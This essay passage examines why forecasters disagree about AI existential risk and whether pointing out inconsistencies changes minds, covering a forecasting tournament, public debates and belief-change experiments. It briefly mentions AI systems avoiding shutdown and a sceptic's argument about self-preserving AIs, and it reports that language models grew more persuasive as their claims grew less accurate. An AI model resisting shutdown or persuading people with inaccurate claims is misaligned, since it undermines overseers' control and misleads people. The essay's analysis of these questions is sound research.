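At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. Both groups reported that sceptics think killing everyone is very hard, that many things would have to go wrong, and that the case for alarm is mostly theoretical. Both also reported that the concerned group thinks alignment is a hard technical problem and that competition makes developers careless. This resembles the ideological Turing test, although the researchers judged the match themselves and didn't check whether readers could tell the real sceptics from the imitators.

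A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out an important argument when they summarized the concerned group's views. The missing argument, which the concerned group had listed first, was that many things would have to go *right* for humanity to survive.

A concerned participant, whom the study calls Teshi, thought the two groups often built their estimates differently. Sceptics multiply the probabilities of the events needed for extinction, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of those needed for survival, so both may be committing the multiple stage fallacy, in opposite directions. The sceptics could repeat nearly every argument they had heard from the concerned group and still miss how that group had reached its estimate.

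### Why no crux closed the gap

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, then chose a few to forecast for an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if the event happened.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table shows the forecasts of two participants, called Blake and Yael in the study. By the researchers' measure, they were the typical pair for this question.

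| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If the tests found the abilities, the gap between Yael and Blake would widen, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The gap would narrow only if the tests found nothing and Yael became less worried. Blake put the chance of finding the abilities at 15 percent, and Yael put it at 31.5 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into about 22 percent, which makes the expected gap roughly 1 percentage point smaller than before, a reduction of about 5 percent.

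Even that small reduction depends on Blake's doubts. If we use Yael's own figure of 31.5 percent, the expected gap hardly changes, because by the conservation of expected evidence Yael's present estimate is an average of the two possible later ones. So if a question barely moves one person's estimate, we can expect it to bring two people closer together only if they disagree about the likely answer.

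The same rule severely limits how far sceptics can expect to move. Someone whose credence in catastrophe is 0.1 percent can't coherently think there is more than a 10 percent chance that new evidence will raise it to 1 percent. The concerned group had much more room to move, since someone at 25 percent could coherently think there was a 75 percent chance of falling to 1 percent, but no question in the study had an effect close to that size.

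Each group's most informative question, among those due to be settled by 2030, was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance that at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares and Christiano, would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. If that happened, the median concerned participant's own estimate would fall from 25 to 6 percent, and the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent if the typical superforecaster came to put extinction from AI at 5 percent or more. Participants probably assumed that people they trusted would have a good reason for changing their minds, rather than planning to copy them.

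Some popular topics hardly affected either group's estimates of AI risk. Neither group's median member would change their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4 percent or more until 2030. The concerned group thought there was a 43 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070, and the sceptics thought there was a 2 percent chance. When asked what such growth would imply, ten participants said more risk, eight said less and four said it made no difference. Some thought it would show that people can control powerful AI, and others thought it would show how powerful AI had become. A critic who proved to sceptics that their own beliefs implied such growth might therefore make some of them less worried.

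These conditional forecasts are also unstable. With ten minutes to answer, the median concerned participant said that two deadly AI incidents of increasing size by 2030 would raise their estimate of the risk to 37 percent. With an hour, the median answer was 17 percent, lower than the group's starting estimate, perhaps because some expected the incidents to frighten governments into acting.

The Institute has since looked for better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method in which experts build branching networks of events, so that each forecast depends on earlier ones. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, who predicted what would happen to society in several hypothetical cases where AI speeds up AI research.

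### Agreement over a thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a much longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
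| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly. Over the whole period the groups' forecasts are surprisingly close, but the concerned group expects the danger to come soon, while the sceptics spread it over many centuries. The question also covers far more than extinction, so two people who both say 40 percent may have quite different disasters in mind. The participants said that forecasts this distant were very uncertain.

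Many sceptics also found their own low estimates alarming. One called a 1 percent risk high, and another said that governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity as they would to a 25 percent chance. People can therefore agree about policy even when their forecasts differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

Experts and superforecasters may also disagree less about narrower questions. In a comment on the forum post *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the Institute's chief executive writes that the two groups have so far been fairly close on AI's contribution to biological and cyber risks.

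### Who has forecast better so far?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
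| Score on MMLU, a broad academic exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the experts gave the AI results about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. But the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because both overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Superforecasters expected slower change than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

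The most accurate forecasters were about as likely as the least accurate to be worried about existential risk, so the record gives no good reason to prefer either side's estimate for 2100. The experts' more accurate forecasts about AI do support their view of how fast it improves. However, the two groups in the 2023 study disagreed mainly about what powerful AI would lead to, and very little about whether AI would become powerful this century.

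The Institute has since asked a panel of experts for further forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the vast majority of these forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the answers came from disagreement between the experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

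Many more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that human-level general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

### Were there any internal critiques?

A few arguments in the 2023 study resemble those in earlier sections. When asked for the sceptics' best arguments, one sceptic answered that self-preserving AIs would want to stop anyone from developing deadlier AIs. This is close to Salib's argument, and it takes its premise from the pessimists' own idea of instrumental convergence.

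Two of the sceptics' forecasts also seemed to conflict. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. Yet the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the sceptics what would happen in the centuries between.

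Some sceptics replied that the remaining few percent of tasks might be the important ones, as with self-driving cars, which could handle most situations years before they could cope with the rest. Others expected robots to lag behind software, or thought that people might choose not to use powerful AI widely. The first reply denies that the result follows, and the other two add a premise. People can check the added premises against events, for example by watching whether progress in robotics is slow.

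Members of the concerned group often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, but several then lowered their estimates because policymakers had started to pay attention. Rosenberg and colleagues noted that these statements and revisions seem inconsistent. One possible explanation is that people are bad at predicting what will change their minds. If so, a target who sincerely says that a premise is a crux may be wrong.

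Neither conflict is known to have led anyone to revise an estimate. Internal critiques may not have persuaded the sceptics anyway, because most such critiques about AI risk are theoretical arguments with several steps, and the sceptics put little weight on arguments like that. Blake said on a call that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", except where the theory rests on something like mathematics. Another sceptic, Gus, had come to distrust thought experiments after discussing many of them at college.

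Readers of the Institute's summary disagreed about whether the sceptics were being reasonable. One thought that an argument that fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough, and added that long arguments about the future are usually wrong and that people who work on AI safety have a personal stake in theirs. Another answered that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who can point to the past. The first reader's case is also weakened by the way the Institute chose the sceptics. It picked people who still gave low estimates in a tournament designed to encourage persuasion, so people whom the arguments could easily persuade were less likely to be in the group.

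People who distrust long arguments can reasonably discount a long critique, because the uncertainties of its steps add up. But that distrust gives them little reason to discount a critique that uses two or three numbers they have just written down. The question about 2450 was of this kind, and the sceptics answered it with reasons rather than refusing to reason about the future.

The study didn't measure whether such questions change minds. The researchers did not assign some pairs to argue from each other's premises and others from their own. They also had no comparison group that only followed the news for those two months, which might have shown how much of the concerned group's change would have happened anyway.

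### Debates, bets and joint statements

Public debates between individuals have had similar problems. In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a blog about whether one AI project could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, but Hanson expected improvements to come from many places and spread through the economy, as in earlier periods of rapid growth. Yudkowsky reasoned largely from ideas about how intelligence works, while Hanson wanted ideas already tested on past cases. The 2023 participants divided in much the same way. Neither man persuaded the other, and they debated the question again in person in 2011.

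In late 2021 MIRI published a series of long written conversations between Yudkowsky and other researchers. In one, Christiano argued that AI would improve more smoothly than Yudkowsky expected. They had trouble finding a near-term event on which their views clearly differed, and ended up comparing forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 16 percent or more, and Christiano put it at about 8 percent. AI reached gold level in July 2025, so an onlooker who had thought both men equally likely to be right should now think Yudkowsky about twice as likely, at least about this sort of progress. That evidence is useful, but it took nearly four years to arrive and has little bearing on whether AI will be dangerous.

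In a more recent exchange, the two sides looked for agreement instead. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. In November 2025, authors from both sides published a joint list of points they agreed on.

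The AI 2027 team accepted that AI will behave like a normal technology until it reaches a strong form of general intelligence, and that this may not happen this decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that such an AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. Both sides said that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments need to be able to see what AI companies are doing. Neither side seems to have given up a forecast, so these were clarifications more than concessions. But critics of either side can now cite premises that side has signed. A similar statement would have spared Barnett and MIRI much of their argument over old essays.

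Other formats make people criticize their own arguments. Boeree's *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy* describes an event at which Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, and Ball, a writer on AI policy, discussed whether governments should regulate advanced AI. After an ordinary debate, each had to make the best case for the other's view, attack his own arguments and look for a joint solution. Attacking your own arguments is a natural way to look for inconsistencies, and you can't misreport your own premises as easily as an opponent can.

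AI may also make these projects easier to run. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used it in a dispute among psychologists about how people perceive minorities, which they describe in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. Rosenberg and colleagues had to discard thirteen conditional forecasts, about 2 percent of the total, because they were logically incoherent. In a collaboration about AI risk, a language model might check forecasts for contradictions while participants could still explain or correct them.

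## Do people change their minds when shown that their beliefs conflict?

Software can now search a set of forecasts for contradictions, but that helps only if people respond to the contradictions it finds. Psychologists have studied these responses since at least 1960, mostly with students and with topics other than AI.

People may hold conflicting beliefs because they have never compared them. *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies* (2004) calculates that a full comparison of a hundred simple statements, each true or false, could take more than 40 quadrillion years, even at a million combinations per second, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to check. The article suggests that people cope by keeping their beliefs in separate sets, so they never compare their beliefs about Walt Whitman, for example, with those about an unrelated subject. A critic who points out a conflict between two such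 beliefs may therefore be telling the holder something new.

### Asking the questions together

In 1960 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that just asking people about related beliefs at the same time would make those beliefs more consistent, because people would notice the conflicts and remove them. He called this the Socratic effect. Robert Wyer later measured consistency by comparing the probability a person gave a conclusion with the average of its probabilities if the premise were true and if it were false, weighted by how likely the person thought each case was. The conservation of expected evidence relies on the same weighted average, with a test in place of the premise and a hypothesis in place of the conclusion.

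Suppose someone gives an 80 percent chance that people build superintelligence this century, a 30 percent chance of an AI catastrophe if they do, and a 5 percent chance if they don't. The overall chance of catastrophe should then be 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 25 percent. If the same person says 5 percent when asked directly, they have to change at least one of the four numbers to be consistent.

Wyer and Albarracín (2005), in *Belief Formation, Organization, and Change*, report that people's answers typically fit this rule to within about 5 percentage points. In 1972, Rosen and Wyer asked people the same questions twice, a week apart, and the answers fitted the rule better the second time. Nobody argued with the participants, and the method used only their own beliefs.

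Henninger and Wyer found in 1976 that people became more consistent over time only if they were asked about the conclusion before the premises. People asked about the premises first were already consistent in the first session. Wyer and Albarracín suggest that it may be easier to adjust a conclusion to fit premises than the reverse. If so, a critic should ask for the premises first, as Aristotle's questioner did, although most people who argue publicly about AI risk announced their conclusions long ago.

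The effect may not be universal either. Norenzayan and Kim found it in 2000 among Western participants but not among Asian ones.

McGuire also found that people whose belief had survived one attack were harder to persuade with a second, even if the second used different arguments. He thought the first attack gave them practice at countering arguments. Wyer and Albarracín add that the first attack may have led people to remove inconsistencies in their beliefs, which would leave the attacked belief better supported. Either way, a failed critique could make its target harder to persuade, and well-known pessimists and optimists about AI have been answering critics for years.

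### Confronting people with their own values

The social psychologist Milton Rokeach ran the best-known experiments on inconsistency. He wanted to make people aware of existing inconsistencies among their own values and attitudes, whereas other researchers tried to change attitudes by getting people to act against their beliefs or by telling them what others thought.

*Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974) describes Rokeach's main study. Students at Michigan State University ranked 18 values in order of importance. The experimenter then showed them the average ranking by 298 students at the university, which put freedom first and equality eleventh. He said this suggested that students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. A second table showed that students active in civil rights ranked equality above freedom, while opponents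 of civil rights ranked equality very low. The experimenter suggested that the opponents might be indifferent to other people's freedom. Finally, the students compared these tables with their own rankings.

A control group only ranked the values. Seeing the tables had large effects for a single session. In follow-ups over the next 15 to 17 months, the students who had seen the tables generally ranked both freedom and equality higher than before, while the control group did not. Those who had seen the tables also became more favourable to racial equality and were more likely to do things like join the NAACP, a civil rights organization.

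But the session gave students their own rankings, other students' rankings and the experimenter's interpretation together. McLellan, who worked with Rokeach, left out one at a time. He recruited 300 students, assigned them at random to four versions of the session or a control group, and asked them to rank the values again four weeks later. The table shows how many places higher each group ranked the two values than the control group did.

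| What the students were given | Equality | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Own rankings, other students' rankings, interpretation | 1.87 | 0.88 |
| Other students' rankings, interpretation | 0.82 | 1.42 |
| Own rankings, other students' rankings | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Own rankings, interpretation | 0.28 | −0.20 |

Both results in the first row and the 1.42 in the second row are statistically significant. The 0.82 is borderline, and chance could easily explain the rest.

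The condition in the last row comes closest to an argument from an opponent's premises. The experimenter told these students that ranking freedom high showed they cared about their own freedom, and that their rank for equality showed how much they cared about other people's freedom. This version had no detectable effect. Students were influenced less by their own rankings than by learning how other students had ranked the values and hearing what that meant.

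McLellan had expected this. He thinks the names of the values are vague, so students don't fully trust their own rankings until they see that the names mean something similar to other people. The critic's added premise may also explain it. The experimenter supplied the idea that a low rank for equality shows indifference to others, and the second table gave students some evidence for it. Without that evidence, they could deny that the conclusion followed.

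Simple conformity is a less likely explanation, because the average student in McLellan's sample ranked equality only tenth, so copying the average would not have raised its rank. But students may have wanted to resemble the civil rights activists, in which case they changed their minds out of admiration rather than because they noticed a conflict in their beliefs.

Experiments in Brown's 1972 thesis also suggest that the content mattered more than the inconsistency. Brown replaced freedom with happiness in the argument, and students still came to value equality more. The effect disappeared when Brown also removed the mention of civil rights. Brown concluded that this mention had made students feel selfish.

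Another failed attempt more closely resembles the disputes about AI. In the early 1970s, a researcher named Waddell tried to make black students at a southern university more militant by telling them that those who ranked world peace first seemed to care more about peace than about the oppression of black people. The students' values differed from a control group's immediately afterwards, but not three or six weeks later. McLellan suspects that Waddell had misjudged how the students saw themselves. If they had never thought that supporting black people meant caring less about peace, they had no conflict to resolve. Barnett's critics at MIRI similarly complained that he had attributed to them a premise they did not hold.

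Schwartz and Inbar-Saban (1988) later applied Rokeach's method to dieting in *Value Self-Confrontation as a Method to Aid in Weight Loss*. They randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to value self-confrontation, a discussion group or no treatment. They told the first group that successful dieters value wisdom more than happiness, and that group lost more weight. This relies on people wanting to be like successful dieters, so it appeals to their sympathies more than to their premises. Grube and colleagues (1994) reviewed research on the method in *Inducing Change in Values, Attitudes, and Behaviors* and found support for long-term effects, but said the psychological mechanism still needed clarification.

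### Contradicting what someone has just said

The experiment most like an internal critique is in Masnick and Koslowski's *Reasoning about Empirical Inconsistencies* (1997). They interviewed college students at length about affirmative action and then pointed out conflicts between their answers. For example, a student might say that affirmative action had done some good and that racism was still a serious problem, but oppose considering race in hiring. The interviewer would then say that some people find these views hard to reconcile, since a policy that works against a continuing problem should presumably continue. They asked a control group only to think further about the issues. Everyone came back a week later to answer the same questions.

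The premises were the student's own, recorded minutes earlier, so the student could not easily deny holding them. The conflicts could also be removed by adding a new premise. The two researchers give the example of someone who has only known dogs that bark and then meets one that doesn't. Learning that this dog has damaged vocal cords resolves the conflict.

Pilot data suggested that students gave more coherent answers after the confrontation because they had modified some of their beliefs. At first they often denied or dismissed the conflict. Later they were more likely to distinguish between cases or appeal to a general principle. In the terms used for Whately's sportsman, they moved from denying that the result follows to adding a premise. But the one-page report of these early results gives no figures and doesn't say whether the revised views were better supported.

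### Hypocrisy

Experiments on hypocrisy concern conflicts between beliefs and conduct, as do the charges against AI companies. In a 1994 experiment, Jeff Stone, Elliot Aronson and colleagues asked students to record a speech urging teenagers to use condoms, and then to recall times when they had failed to do so themselves. Afterwards, about five in six of these students bought condoms, compared with half or fewer of those who only recorded the speech, only recalled their failures or only received information. The groups were small.

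The premise here is the audience's own, since the students had just argued for it. But they resolved the conflict by changing their behaviour, and the experiment gave them little reason to ask whether the belief was true. A company accused of building what it warns about could likewise become consistent by no longer building it or no longer warning about it.

The usual explanation for such results is cognitive dissonance, the theory that people find inconsistency uncomfortable and change something to relieve it. In a classic test, people write an essay for a position they oppose. According to the theory, those who feel free to refuse should change their attitudes more, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated this test in many laboratories,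 using an essay in favour of higher tuition fees. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that students moved towards the position they had defended, but those who had a choice moved no more than those who did not.

Sleegers regards the attitude shift itself as some support for the theory. But writing the essay may have made students think of good reasons for higher fees, in which case they responded to arguments rather than to a conflict between what they believed and what they did.

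### Arguing from the audience's moral values

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy from the audience's values, which the arguer may not share. In experiments published in 2015, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that conservatives supported universal health care more when they read that it would mean fewer diseased Americans than when they read that it was fair. Liberals supported military spending more when they read that the armed forces help poor people and minorities get ahead. When Feinberg and Willer asked people to write an argument to persuade the other side, fewer than one in ten appealed to the other side's values.

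In these moral reframing arguments, the audience already accepts one premise, that purity or fairness matters, and the persuader supplies the factual premise. The arguments don't depend on a conflict among the reader's existing beliefs. A conservative can consistently oppose universal health care and care about disease, and the message just gives them a new reason to support it. A later experiment by Jan Voelkel and Feinberg comes closer to an internal critique. They told conservatives that Donald Trump had been disloyal to the country, and support for Trump fell. Readers who valued loyalty then had a reason, by their own standard, to think less of a candidate they liked, but they still had to accept the experimenters' account of what Trump had done.

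### What language models add

AI makes it easier to test whether tailored arguments work, because it can write a different one for each of thousands of people. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school education with 1,819. GPT-4 challenged each person's position by writing a generic message, writing a message tailored to that person, arguing with them over six turns, or conducting a "motivational interview", in which it asked questions to draw out the person's own reasons for changing their mind.

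Most of these approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with control groups. Neither tailoring nor conversation did significantly better than the generic message, even though the experiments were large enough to detect a 2-point difference.

This result is only weak evidence against arguing from an opponent's premises, because the tailoring used demographic and political characteristics. If you know someone is a 60-year-old Republican, you can better guess what they will like, but not which of their beliefs conflict. The motivational interview is more relevant, because the AI gave no new information or arguments and worked with whatever the person said. This approach was often the least effective, and on immigration it had no significant effect. However, the AI did not point out contradictions either.

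Argyle and colleagues also found that people mostly had not come to see their opponents as more reasonable, even when they had moved closer to their opponents' position.

Other experiments suggest that people change their minds mainly because of the information they are given. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans explain a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4, which responded to each person's own reasons. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the change lasted at least two months. In a 2025 follow-up, the effect largely disappeared when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without using facts or evidence, so engaging with people's premises probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

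Showing people that their reasoning is faulty usually involves giving them new information, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* proposes that pointing out logical flaws can change beliefs, but its example uses figures comparing what banks receive from taxpayers with what they pay in special taxes. A test that separated the two effects would show one group only its own earlier statements, side by side, and give another group only new facts. Masnick and Koslowski's design is close to the first half of that test.

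Facts may also matter less in debates between experts. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory often hasn't heard the evidence against it, whereas Yudkowsky and Christiano have known most of each other's evidence for years. A critique built from the other's own beliefs might be the only new thing either can offer, or it might have as little effect as the motivational interview.

### Changing minds about AI risk

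AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. The first estimates had a mean of 24 percent and a median of 11 percent.

When the argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. In the main poll of 500 people, which left out the counterarguments, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, with 20 percent of people raising their estimates and 15 percent lowering them. If people were equally likely to move either way, a gap that large between the two groups would appear roughly one time in fifteen.

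Much of the change in people's estimates was probably noise. Estimates given with a slider moved more in both directions, perhaps because people couldn't find the same spot twice. One person called an argument quite compelling and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to 0. The pollsters also included a dummy argument, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third worst at raising estimates but third best for how compelling people found it.

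The argument from expert opinion did worst. One reader suggested that this was because it gave 5 percent as an example of what experts believe, well below the average participant's starting estimate. If so, the participants responded sensibly to information that was meant to alarm them.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after.

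Their average estimate of the risk, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Previous knowledge of the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
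| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most and gained the most confidence. Before the event, people who knew more about the subject gave about the same estimates as people who knew less. Afterwards, the newcomers were more worried than the experts. They may have learned something the experts already knew, or heard a strong case without knowing the replies to it.

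None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, but that is weak evidence that experts are different. If they had been as likely to do so as the people who knew "a great deal", there would still have been about an 8 percent chance of none doing so. Kestin and Soares both took part in the event, and Soares was arguing for the conclusion that the survey measured. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and the survey had no comparison group or later follow-up. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates, though the survey was anonymous.

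Neither study tested an internal critique. AI Impacts assigned arguments without regard to what people believed, and Soares made a general case to strangers. The results suggest that an hour of argument can shift the views of interested newcomers by several points, and that reading one paragraph changes the public's views very little.

### Would a more consistent person be more accurate?

The experiments mostly measured students or members of the public, usually after a session of an hour or less, on questions where they had little to lose by changing their answers. Internal critiques about AI risk are mostly aimed at people who have written books on the subject, employ others to work on it, or run companies that depend on it. The long collaborations between forecasters come closer to that situation, but they did not test internal critique.

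Even a successful experiment would not show whether the people who changed their minds were now closer to the truth. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave some reason to hope that they would be. He proved that for any set of credences that breaks the rules of probability, there is a set that obeys them and has a lower total squared error whatever happens.

A person might give a 60 percent chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 and, when asked on another day, a 60 percent chance that it does not. The table shows the total squared error for these forecasts and for three ways of making them consistent.

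| Chance of catastrophe / no catastrophe | Error if it happens | Error if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% (inconsistent) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 40% / 60% | 0.72 | 0.32 |

When someone notices that two of their estimates conflict, splitting the difference is guaranteed to improve accuracy, but only very slightly. Giving up one estimate completely helps a lot if they keep the better one and hurts a lot if they keep the worse one, and they can't tell which is better just from noticing the conflict.

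In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that language models were most persuasive when their messages contained many factual claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.
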